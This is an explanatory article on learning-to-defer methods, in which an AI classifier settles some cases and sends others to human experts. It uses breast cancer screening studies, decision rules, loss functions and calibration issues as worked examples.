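# Learning to Defer: AI Systems That Send Only Some Cases to Human Experts

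## What a deferral system does

A deferral system decides some cases itself and sends the others to a human expert. For example, it may send some mammograms or chest X-rays to a radiologist, or some social network posts to a content moderator. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains the rule for choosing which cases to send. The training uses past cases that both the model and an expert have answered and whose correct answers are now known.

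Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split a deferral system into two functions. The *classifier* gives an answer for the case, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The *rejector* determines whether that answer stands or the expert takes over. Its name comes from older research on classifiers that may decline, or "reject", a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case next. The expert may have information that the classifier lacks, for instance because privacy rules keep it out of the software.

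### One mammogram

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a deferral system on past exams from eight sites of the German screening programme. Vara, the Berlin company whose software they tested, paid for the work.

A woman without symptoms comes for screening, and the site takes four X-ray images, two of each breast. The classifier, a neural network, uses them to compute a cancer score. In this design, the rejector is just a pair of thresholds on that score. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system files the exam as normal and no radiologist reads it. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system marks the exam as suspicious, and in the simulation that decision was also final. If the score is in between, the system sends the exam to a radiologist, who reads the images without seeing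 the classifier's output.

Exams at either end of the scale are *AI-closed cases*, which the system settles without human review. Those in the middle are *deferred cases*. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system settles alone. On exams from two sites not used in training, the system correctly filed 63.0% as normal. Coverage was a little higher, since it also includes exams at the suspicious end and those wrongly filed as normal. The figure varies widely with the setting. For chest X-rays, the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found shares from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, largely depending on whether the patients came from the general population or a higher-risk group.

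To score the system, Leibig and colleagues needed a *reference standard*, which is what a study treats as the true answer. They used biopsy results to establish cancer and counted an exam as normal only if follow-up screening at least 24 months later found no cancer.

The lower threshold was set so that 97% of the cancers in a separate set of exams scored above it. The other 3% scored in the range that the system files as normal. Each of these is a *confident error*, a wrong answer on a case that the system treated as safe to settle alone. These errors are acceptable in this design because dividing the exams between the system and a radiologist still missed fewer cancers than having one radiologist read them all.

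A rejector can also be a separate model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system built largely at Google and DeepMind. Its small second model takes the classifier's confidence score and either accepts the classifier's answer or sends the case to the ordinary clinical workflow, again with no AI output attached. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) shows the typical pattern, in which cases with very low or very high scores stay with the classifier and those in between go to the clinician. Because this rejector never receives the image, it cannot distinguish a cancer with a near-zero score from a healthy breast with the same score.

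### The screening programme and its terms

Breast cancer screening programmes already rely on human readers before they add a deferral system. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most other countries use *double reading*, in which two readers review every exam separately, though in some programmes the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains.

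Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the German version. Two radiologists read independently. If either finds the exam suspicious, it goes to a *consensus conference*, where both of them and at least one head radiologist discuss it. If the suspicion survives, the programme *recalls* the woman, which means that it calls her back for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI. British centres use *arbitration* instead: further readers settle disagreements, and at some centres they review every proposed recall. (Machine-learning papers also use "recall" as a name for sensitivity, which is a different thing.)

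Eisemann and colleagues collected data on 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their exam sent to a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have breast cancer. So roughly 36 of the 42 recalls were *false positives*, meaning the women did not have cancer. The *positive predictive value* of recall, the share of recalled women who have cancer, was 14.9%.

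*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom a reader or system flags, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A missed cancer is a *false negative*. At Leibig and colleagues' two outside sites, single radiologists had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. At that specificity, there are 66 false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, who make up more than 99% of those screened. Programmes therefore hold a conference between the first reading and the recall.

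Sensitivity depends heavily on the reference standard, mostly because of interval cancers. An *interval cancer* is diagnosed because of symptoms that appear after a negative screen and before the next planned one. These make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow fast and were not yet present at the screen, some do not show on a mammogram, and some were missed by the reader.

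Leibig and colleagues' data included only cancers found by screening, with no interval cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used 39 months of follow-up on British women and counted interval cancers as well as cancers from the next screening round. By that standard, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48.0%, since 371 of the 723 cancers came to light only after the screening episode. The gap between 48% and 87% doesn't show that the British readers were worse, because the two studies counted different cancers. When a deferral system is tested on data without interval cancers, a tumour that both radiologists overlooked and the classifier scored as normal is not counted as an error for the radiologists or the classifier.

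### Four other arrangements

Much of the research on AI in screening concerns arrangements that resemble deferral but differ in who looks at the case and who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who looks at the case | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral system | The model on every case, a human only on deferred cases | The model on AI-closed cases, the human side on deferred cases |
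| AI advice on every case | The model and a human on every case | The human |
| AI as independent second reader | The model and one human on every case, more humans in arbitration | Human arbitrators if the two disagree; otherwise usually their shared verdict |
| AI that only sorts the queue | The model and a human on every case | The human |
| A human who chooses when to consult the AI | A human on every case, with AI output when the human wants it | The human |

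*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, most commonly of software used as an independent second reader. In this arrangement, the software replaces one of the two human readers, and a person settles disagreements. Two of the studies also tried a version without arbitration, in which suspicion from either the software or the radiologist was enough for a recall. The software could therefore add recalls but could not dismiss an exam that the radiologist found suspicious, and a radiologist still read every exam.

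When software gives advice on every case, the human expert makes every decision. In two of the 13 studies, radiologists saw the software's marks or scores during their normal reading and decided how to use them.

Queue sorting changes how soon a human reads the exam. Researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, ran a risk model on 4,145 screening mammograms as they came in at a clinic serving poorer patients. The model flagged 525, and the clinic offered those women an immediate reading. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports that 94 women received one. Women with low scores waited the usual time for a radiologist to read their exams.

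In Eisemann and colleagues' German study, radiologists chose when to consult the AI, deciding exam by exam whether to open the viewer that had AI support. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, study a similar arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's message and then chooses whether to rely on it. They treat this as the reverse of learning to defer, because the rejector is now the person's mental model of where the AI is reliable. Even after they taught crowd workers with selected examples from a question-answering task, only around half correctly worked out where the AI went wrong.

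The word "triage" is confusing because authors use it both for systems that close cases and for systems that don't. Sossavi and colleagues group three designs under it. In gate-keeper triage, the software files low-risk exams as normal and humans read the rest, so it is a deferral system that closes cases only at the low-risk end. Decision referral, the design of Leibig and colleagues, also lets the software recall women at the high-risk end. In risk allocation, people read every exam, and only the number of readers varies. The registry entry for EDITH, a British randomised trial, also describes an arm "using AI for triage" (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*). But EDITH does not test deferral, because a human expert will read every image, according to Britain's Health Research Authority, and standard human arbitration will settle the final decisions.

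Some systems combine deferral with AI advice. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), the rejector can let the classifier decide, defer to the expert, or defer and show the expert the AI's output as guidance. It chooses the third option only when it predicts that the guidance will help.

### Why programmes want deferral

One reason to send only some cases to human experts is a shortage of radiologists. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, forecast to reach 40% by 2028. In Germany, radiologists interpret hundreds of screening images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Eisemann and colleagues expect this workload to grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

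An AI second reader relieves only part of this. In Warren and colleagues' study, it halved the number of ordinary human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, because the software and the first reader disagreed more often than two humans had. Deferral can go further, since a closed case needs no human reading. A Spanish trial tested the gate-keeper version on 31,301 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of the exams bypassed the radiologists under this strategy. The trial ran standard double reading in parallel, according to the abstract carried by France's Institut national du cancer. Its closed cases therefore still had human readings for comparison, which a programme that adopted deferral to save labour would not have.

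The other reason is that the model and the expert may err on different cases, which is known as *complementarity*. Sun and colleagues found an example in chest X-rays read by real radiologists. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 92.0% for the AI and 91.9% for the pooled radiologists, but it varied by finding. The AI was well ahead on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures, while the radiologists did better on some other findings. If a rejector can learn that pattern, it can send each case to whichever side is more likely to get it right. It may fail to learn the pattern, though. On these X-rays, plain deferral, without the guidance option, was no more accurate than the AI alone.

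The two reasons can conflict. Saving labour favours high coverage, but the higher the coverage, the fewer cases people see. In the four other arrangements, a person looks at every case and so has some chance, though perhaps a slim one, to notice a mistake by the model. In the German study, the median reading took 16 seconds when the software had tagged the exam as normal and 30 seconds when the exam had no tag. Still, Mozannar and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the final decision with a human, because people can adapt when conditions differ from those in training and can "detect any unexpected model errors".

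Deferral limits an expert's chances to catch the model's mistakes in two ways. She never sees the cases the AI closes, which include its confident errors. In the designs of both Leibig and colleagues and Dvijotham and colleagues, she also doesn't see the classifier's answer on the deferred cases, so she can't disagree with it. Her own reading of a hard exam may be excellent, but she doesn't learn whether the model would have got it wrong.

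## When the expert should get the case

In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, a radiologist gets an exam when the cancer score is intermediate, regardless of how well radiologists read such exams. This is an old way to divide cases, and under some conditions it is the best one. When the expert's accuracy varies between kinds of case, a rule that accounts for this does better, and it sometimes keeps the hardest cases away from the expert.

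### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) assigned losses to a character-recognition machine's errors, rejections and correct readings, then looked for the design with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1, a correct reading has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a fixed loss c.

Write x for what the classifier sees, such as the four images of a mammogram, and P(y | x) for the probability that the true answer is y given x. The classifier's best guess is the most probable answer, so its chance of being wrong is 1 − max P(y | x). That is the expected cost of answering, and the cost of rejecting is c. *Chow's rule* picks the cheaper option:

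reject when max P(y | x) ≤ 1 − c

With two possible answers, the rule rejects cases in a middle band of probabilities, as in the mammogram example. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 80%, answers "negative" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Raising c narrows the band, which disappears at c = 0.5 because the more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

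The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A rougher measure of confidence can still be useful if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. More precisely, *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases a system keeps, provided that no band of confidence has higher accuracy than the cases above it. When Doku split film ratings by date, so that tastes could drift between training and test, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings violated this condition as often as choosing cases at random did.

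A confidence measure that meets this condition improves accuracy on the cases the AI closes, but the calculation leaves out accuracy on the deferred cases. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, c, to each deferred case, whether the person who takes over is right or wrong.

### Who is more likely to be right

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty for deferring in Chow's rule with the expert's own error on the case. Its example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model hands over any case that might be one. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows some other disease well, the model should hand over more of those cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

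The quantity to minimise is then the loss of the whole system, classifier and expert together. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer and m the expert's. Let r(x) be 1 if the rejector defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and let I(…) be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all cases (E), the loss is

L(h, r) = E{ (1 − r(x)) · I(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · I(m ≠ y) + c · r(x) }

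The first term counts the classifier's errors on cases the AI closes, and the second counts the expert's errors on deferred cases. The third adds c each time the expert is used. Mozannar and Sontag analyse the version without the third term and note that one can add it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) write it as a separate term, as here, in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*.

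The best rule follows directly. Each case adds either the classifier's expected error or the expert's expected error plus c, and the choice on one case doesn't affect any other. So the total is lowest when the system takes the smaller amount every time:

defer when P(m = y | x) − c ≥ max P(y | x)

If the expert's time is free, this rule defers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best possible classifier. The charge c is measured in errors, so setting c = 0.05 means the programme will use up to twenty expert readings to prevent one error.

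The right-hand side assumes a classifier that always gives the most probable answer, which real classifiers don't. For a fixed classifier, the expert's chance of being right on x should be compared with the classifier's actual chance. Soen and colleagues state the rule in this form, saying that the system should defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c.

Chow's rule is still correct if the expert has the same error rate e on every case. The condition then becomes max P(y | x) ≤ 1 − (e + c), which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of e + c, as Madras and colleagues prove. The rejector therefore needs only confidence. When her error rate varies, the cases to defer are those that are, in the words of Soen and colleagues, "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert".

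### An example with three types of case

Suppose that cases come in three types, and that the system can tell from x which type it has. The figures are invented.

| Type | Share of cases | Model right | Expert right | Model's errors per 1,000 cases | Expert's errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 98% | 95% | 14 | 35 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 90% | 40 | 20 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 55% | 40 | 45 |
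| All | 100% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 94 | 100 |

If expert time is free, the optimal rule defers only type B cases. The system then makes 14 + 20 + 40 = 74 errors per 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 92.6%. Although the model is more accurate than the expert overall, deferring a fifth of the cases raises accuracy two percentage points above that of the model alone.

If the system defers the 10% of cases on which the model is least certain, it defers only type C, on which the expert does worse than the model. The system then makes 99 errors, and its accuracy of 90.1% is lower than the model's alone. The next most uncertain cases are type B, and deferring those as well raises accuracy to 92.1%. That is still below the optimum, and it takes 300 expert readings per 1,000 cases instead of 200. A single confidence threshold can't send type B to the expert without also sending type C.

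Type C cases are hard for everyone. They may need another test or a different specialist, but sending them to this expert adds five errors per 1,000 cases and uses up 100 readings.

If using the expert's time carries a penalty c per case, the system should still defer type B cases as long as c is below 0.10, because she is 10 percentage points more likely to be right on them. If she has time for only 100 cases per 1,000, she should review only type B cases, which prevents 10 errors and brings accuracy to 91.6%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally, in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, that a system with a limited number of reviews should defer the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review saves no more than the one before.

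Yu and colleagues also point out that deferring a set of cases raises accuracy only if the expert is more accurate than the model on those cases. Their model predicted which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and it was right 92.7% of the time. For one set of deferred days, they calculated that an expert would have to be right about 93% of the time to match the model, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the decisions worse. In the experiment, the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%.

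In the three-type example, suppose the expert's accuracy on type B drops from 90% to 78%. She is now worse than the model on every type, so the rule never defers. A drop of this size is plausible within a single day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The optimal rule then depends on the time as well as on x, so the same exam might go to a radiologist at eight o'clock but stay with the model at eleven. Mou and colleagues built a rejector that takes the expert's recent record into account. It beat the standard kind on three tasks, although all the experts were simulated.

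The rejector also needs enough information to tell the types apart. In the example, the model's confidence score is enough, because a rejector could defer cases with scores near 80% and keep those near 60%. But if some type B and type C cases had the same score, a rejector that uses only the score, like CoDoC's, could not tell them apart.

Madras and colleagues studied an expert whose reliability varied between cases, using records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. Their "expert" was a second neural network. They made it unreliable on younger defendants by flipping its answers for them with a probability of 30%, which left it less accurate overall than the model. A pair of thresholds on the model's score couldn't account for this difference, so they trained a rejector that also used the defendant's data. At every deferral rate, it gave higher accuracy than a rejector trained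 to ignore the expert, and the best combinations of model and expert were more accurate than either alone. Their rejector deferred more of the older defendants, on whom the expert was reliable, and fewer of the younger ones.

This confirms the arithmetic of the three types on real records, but the test was fairly easy because the expert's weakness depended on age, which was one of the rejector's inputs. A clinician's weaknesses may not depend on anything the software records.

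### What the expert knows and the model doesn't

An expert who sees only x can never be more accurate than a perfect model of x, because her answer depends only on x and perhaps some noise, and no answer chosen that way is right more often than the most probable one. If the classifier were perfect in this sense, the optimal rule would never need to defer to her. Deferring to an expert who looks at the same images as the classifier helps only because real classifiers are imperfect, so this reason for deferring weakens as classifiers improve.

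An expert with *side information*, meaning relevant facts that are not in x, is not subject to this limit. Mou and colleagues point out that she can outperform even the best possible classifier. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who has the patient's medical records while the software has only the chest X-ray. In breast screening, the side information might be a family history, physical examination findings or earlier mammograms.

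Suppose 100 women have current images that all show the same faint shadow, and 30 of them have cancer. No model of these images can be right about more than 70 of the women, however much data its developers collect. A radiologist with the earlier images can see whose shadow has grown and might be right about 90, so the rule defers all 100 exams. The rejector needs only past records in which experts did better than the model on exams that look like these, not the earlier images. Mozannar and Sontag consider recognising such exams from x alone the hard part of the task.

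One limit of the rejector is that it has to treat everyone with the same x alike, so it uses the expert's average accuracy over all of them. In the same example, suppose a woman has a strong family history of breast cancer but her images look entirely ordinary. Cancer is so rare among women with images like hers that the model and the radiologist are both almost always right, and a reading isn't worth its cost. The system closes the exam without anyone looking at her history, even if that history would have changed the radiologist's mind.

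Side information also affects how to read a table like the one above. If the expert's accuracy comes from a study in which radiologists saw only the current images, it may understate how accurate the same radiologists are in a clinic with full records. A rule fitted to those figures might never defer, because the expert looks worse than the classifier on every type of case, even though she would do better on some of them in practice. Conversely, once developers add earlier mammograms to the classifier's inputs, the radiologist loses part of her advantage, and a rule based on the old comparison defers too often.

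The early experiments don't show how much side information helps in practice. Madras and colleagues told their simulated expert whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which the model didn't know. The expert's error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the model. But no judge could have had that information in advance, and for the violent reoffenders it revealed the outcome being predicted.

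### When errors have unequal costs

So far, every error has counted the same. But in screening, a missed cancer may lead to a woman's death, while a needless recall means anxiety and another appointment. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss can assign a different penalty to each combination of true answer and decision, though most of their analysis counts errors equally. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes methods for learning to defer because they often assume symmetric losses.

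Unequal error costs can reverse the decision on a whole type of case. In the three-type example, the model makes 2 errors per 100 type A cases and the expert makes 5. Suppose the model's errors are all missed cancers, each costing as much as 100 expert readings, and the expert's are all needless recalls, each costing as much as 3 readings. Per 100 cases, the model's errors cost 200, while the expert's errors cost 15 and her time costs 100, for a total of 115. The rule therefore defers type A to the expert, even though she makes more errors.

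The ratio of 100 to 3 to 1 comes from Yu and colleagues, who used it for a missed warm day, a false alarm and a review. They chose it for illustration and did not measure it. Applied to screening, it shows how the thresholds move. Let p be the probability of cancer given the images. The system has three options:

- File the exam as normal, at an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed cancer.
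- Recall the woman without a reading, at an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a needless recall.
- Defer, at the cost of one reading plus the expected cost of the reader's own errors.

The system takes the cheapest option, which gives these thresholds:

| Cost of missed cancer : needless recall : reading | Reader | File as normal if p is below | Recall without a reading if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
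| 3 : 3 : 1 | Never wrong | 33% | 67% |
| 100 : 3 : 1 | Never wrong | 1.0% | 67% |
| 500 : 3 : 1 | Never wrong | 0.2% | 67% |
| 100 : 3 : 1 | Right on 95% of women with cancer and 95% of those without | 1.2% | 24% |
| 100 : 3 : 1 | Sensitivity 87.2%, specificity 93.4% | 1.4% | 12% |

When the two errors are equally serious, the band of deferred exams is symmetric. If the reader is perfect, assigning a greater loss to a missed cancer lowers the lower threshold and leaves the upper one unchanged. A "no cancer" answer then needs to be at least 99% certain, while a "cancer" answer needs only 67%. Chow's original rule doesn't allow for this difference because it uses one confidence threshold for all answers. The general form of the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) accounts for it by rejecting a case when every answer has a higher expected loss than rejection.

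The last row uses the accuracy of the single radiologists at Leibig and colleagues' two outside sites, who missed about one cancer in eight. If a woman has a 30% chance of cancer, the risk of a radiologist missing it alone outweighs the harm of a needless recall, so it is better to recall her at once. This assumes that radiologists miss the same share of cancers at every value of p. If they miss fewer of the more obvious cancers, the upper threshold rises again.

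The lower threshold matters more for screening, because most exams are near it. In Eisemann and colleagues' German data, about 6 in 1,000 women turned out to have cancer, so the average woman has a p of 0.6% before anyone looks at her images. If a missed cancer counted as much as 100 readings, the rule would be to file her exam as normal without reading it. Programmes evidently give a missed cancer more weight than that. Reading 1,000 exams to find 6 cancers is worthwhile only if finding each cancer is worth at least 167 readings, or more than 330 with two readers per exam. Anyone who sets a deferral system's thresholds makes this kind of choice, even if they express it as a target sensitivity, as Leibig and colleagues did with 97%.

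A low threshold also requires very accurate probabilities. A system that closes exams below 1% has to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, and errors that rare leave few examples to learn from. Yu and colleagues had this problem with the river data. They trained a separate model to estimate the classifier's risk of error, and it ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did. Yet decisions based on the model had an average loss of 0.567 review units a day and sent 44% of days for review, compared with 0.416 units and 31% for Chow's confidence rule. The model had to find a 1% threshold from 1,195 past days, and the classifier had been wrong on about 98 of them.

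Two learning-to-defer methods, adapted to an already fixed classifier, did even worse, with costs of 1.048 and 1.310, whereas having a perfect reviewer check every day would have had a cost of 1. These methods had little to exploit in this test because the simulated reviewer was equally good on every kind of day. Chow's rule did not always have the lowest cost, though. Across 12 off-the-shelf classifiers, the error-risk model had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six, and a recalibrated confidence measure that takes the predicted answer into account also had a lower cost on six.

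## How a system learns the rule from data

For each case, the optimal rule compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that the expert is right. Nobody can observe either chance directly, so developers have to train the classifier and the rejector on past cases, where they can see only whether the model and the expert were each right or wrong.

### What a training record holds

Each training record contains the case x, the true answer y and the expert's answer m. For a mammogram, these could be the four images, the biopsy or follow-up result, and one radiologist's verdict. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Who Should Predict?* that y and m are distinct even when both come from people. In their chest X-ray example, y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists and m the answer of a radiologist outside that group. If she had been part of the group, the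 records would overstate her accuracy, because her own opinion would help decide whether she was right.

On the training data, the system's loss is a count of errors. Training a neural network means changing its weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A count of errors gives no such direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every decision the same. The count stays flat until a case crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. The best classifier also depends on which cases the rejector leaves to it, and the best rejector depends on how well the classifier does on them.

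Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function used in place of the count. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, gives the optimal rule. The loss that Madras and colleagues used on the criminal records was not consistent. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate for tasks with any number of possible answers.

### "Defer" as an extra class

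Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the network can give. A mammogram network with the two classes "cancer" and "no cancer" gets a third output. The network computes a score g for each output, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(g_i) / (sum of exp(g_j) over all classes and "defer")

If a class has the largest output, the system gives that answer. If "defer" has the largest output, the expert gets the case. The loss on one training record is

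loss = −log p_y − I(m = y) · log p_defer

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training a classifier. It falls as the output for the true answer rises. The second term applies only when the expert was right on the case, and it falls as the "defer" output rises. Since the outputs sum to 1, raising one of these two outputs leaves less room for the other. When the expert was wrong, only the first term applies, so training pushes the network to classify the case correctly itself.

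To see why this gives the optimal rule, suppose that 100 women have images that look the same to the network. Of these, 80 have cancer, and the radiologist is right about 90. Added up over the 100 records, the loss is

−80 · log p_cancer − 20 · log p_no cancer − 90 · log p_defer

A sum like this is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the three numbers in front of the logarithms. Those add up to 190, so the best outputs are 80/190, 20/190 and 90/190, or 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. The output for "defer" is the largest, so the system sends these women's exams to the radiologist.

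In general, if the expert's chance of being right on x is q, then at the optimum each class output is P(y | x)/(1 + q) and the "defer" output is q/(1 + q). These all have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when q exceeds the highest P(y | x). This is the optimal rule when the expert's time is free. If the radiologist were right about only 70 of the 100 women, the outputs would be 0.47 for "cancer", 0.12 for the other class and 0.41 for "defer", so the system would answer "cancer" itself.

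The method needs only one more output and a different loss function, so it adds almost no computation to training. Mozannar and Sontag also include a setting, α, that multiplies the first term of the loss on cases the expert got right. Setting α below 1 shifts training away from cases the expert can handle and toward those she gets wrong. However, the loss is guaranteed to be consistent only at α = 1.

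### Estimates above 100%

A programme may want to know q itself as well as whether to defer, for instance to weigh the charge c for the expert's time against her chance of being right. At the optimum, q equals p_defer/(1 − p_defer). In the example, that is 0.47/0.53, or about 0.9, which is the correct value.

The "defer" output should never exceed one half, the value for an expert who is always right, but the softmax doesn't prevent this. An output of 0.6 gives an estimated 150% chance that the expert is right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images.

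Capping the estimates at 1 left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between the estimated chance that the expert was right and how often the expert was right. For a large group of images, the capped estimates also wrongly implied that the expert could not make a mistake. The system can still defer the right cases, because deferral depends only on which output is largest. But the estimates are a poor basis for setting thresholds, ranking cases when experts can read only a limited number, or telling a hospital how much risk remains after deferral.

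Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. Each output lies between 0 and 1, independently of the others. This cut the average gap to 3.01 points, and accuracy in their tests was as good as before or better. However, the class outputs no longer sum to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that such models may perform poorly when data are scarce or one class is rare, as cancer is in screening. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to the older loss rather than the softmax. That loss treats "defer" in the same way as the classes. They kept the softmax, changed the loss to remove this symmetry, and obtained valid estimates.

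### Underfitting when deferral has a price

Both the softmax loss and the yes-or-no version run into difficulty when the expert's time has a fixed charge c. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the charge adds a hidden term to the loss. It gives every possible answer, including the wrong ones, a weight of c, as if each might be true. (In Mozannar and Sontag's original version, this affects only the cases the expert gets wrong.)

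When the true answer is certain from x and the expert is always wrong, the best output is (1 + c)/(1 + L · c) for the true answer and c/(1 + L · c) for each wrong answer, where L is the number of possible answers. If c is 0.1 and there are two answers, these are 0.92 and 0.08, and the network can easily learn the difference. With 100 answers, they are 0.10 and 0.009. The true answer still comes first, so the loss remains consistent, but the gap is so small that a network trained on limited data often confuses the two. The classifier then does badly even on its training cases, which is called *underfitting*. Narasimhan and colleagues saw training accuracy fall as c rose on a set of photographs with 100 categories. By the same arithmetic, underfitting should be minor for a system that chooses only between "cancer" and "no cancer" but could be severe for one that chooses among dozens of skin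 conditions.

Their first repair is to train the network without c. Developers then estimate the model's and the expert's chances of error on each case, and include c only when comparing them. A programme can therefore change c without retraining anything, for example when it loses a radiologist. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the resulting loss exceeds the optimum by no more than an amount proportional to the errors in the two estimates, so good estimates of q matter for deferral decisions as well as for reporting. The second repair is to freeze the classifier and train only the rejector with c included, so that c can affect which cases are deferred without changing the classifier's answers.

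### Why an exact solution is hard

A consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and unrestricted models. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied very simple models instead. Their classifier uses a straight line to separate "yes" from "no", and their rejector uses another to separate deferred cases from the rest. With more than two measurements, each line becomes a flat surface. They built an artificial data set on which a pair of lines makes no errors, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair.

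They also proved that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when an errorless pair exists. By contrast, it is easy to find a single errorless line for an ordinary classifier when one exists.

The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only when the rejector keeps the case and the classifier labels it "yes". These cases form the region on the correct side of both lines. An efficient way to train this system would also be an efficient way to learn such regions from examples, which computer scientists already knew was hard.

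For small problems, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method, a *mixed-integer linear program*. It has two yes-or-no variables per record, one for whether the rejector defers the case and one for whether the classifier gets it wrong. A standard solver searches for the pair of lines with the fewest errors. The program can also include constraints, such as a maximum share of deferred cases or equal error rates across demographic groups. It becomes too slow on large data sets, so for those they designed a new surrogate loss that is guaranteed to lead to a pair with no errors whenever the chosen type of model contains one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops losses that have both this guarantee and the ordinary kind of consistency.

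To apply a linear model to complex images such as mammograms, developers often take a large pretrained network and train only its last layer, which is linear. This suits learning to defer because records with both a true answer and an expert's answer are expensive, and a small model needs fewer of them.

### Training both parts or only the rejector

*Joint training*, for example with the softmax loss, fits the classifier and rejector together. *Two-stage training* first fits the classifier for accuracy on all cases, then fits a rejector to work with that classifier.

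Mozannar and Sontag describe a situation in which the second approach fails. The data fall into two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line can separate the classes, while a straight line works well on the smaller group. A linear classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. Joint training sends the larger group to the expert and fits the classifier's line to the smaller one.

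The possible loss from two-stage training depends on how flexible the classifier is. Charusaie and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that a type of model can fit whatever their labels. For some combination of data and expert, two-stage training makes at least 1/(d + 1) more errors per case than joint training. A linear model with nine measurements has a d of 10, so the loss can reach 9 percentage points or more. For a large neural network, d is so large that this minimum worst-case loss is tiny. A flexible classifier can do well on every group of cases at once, so it doesn't need to know which ones the expert will take.

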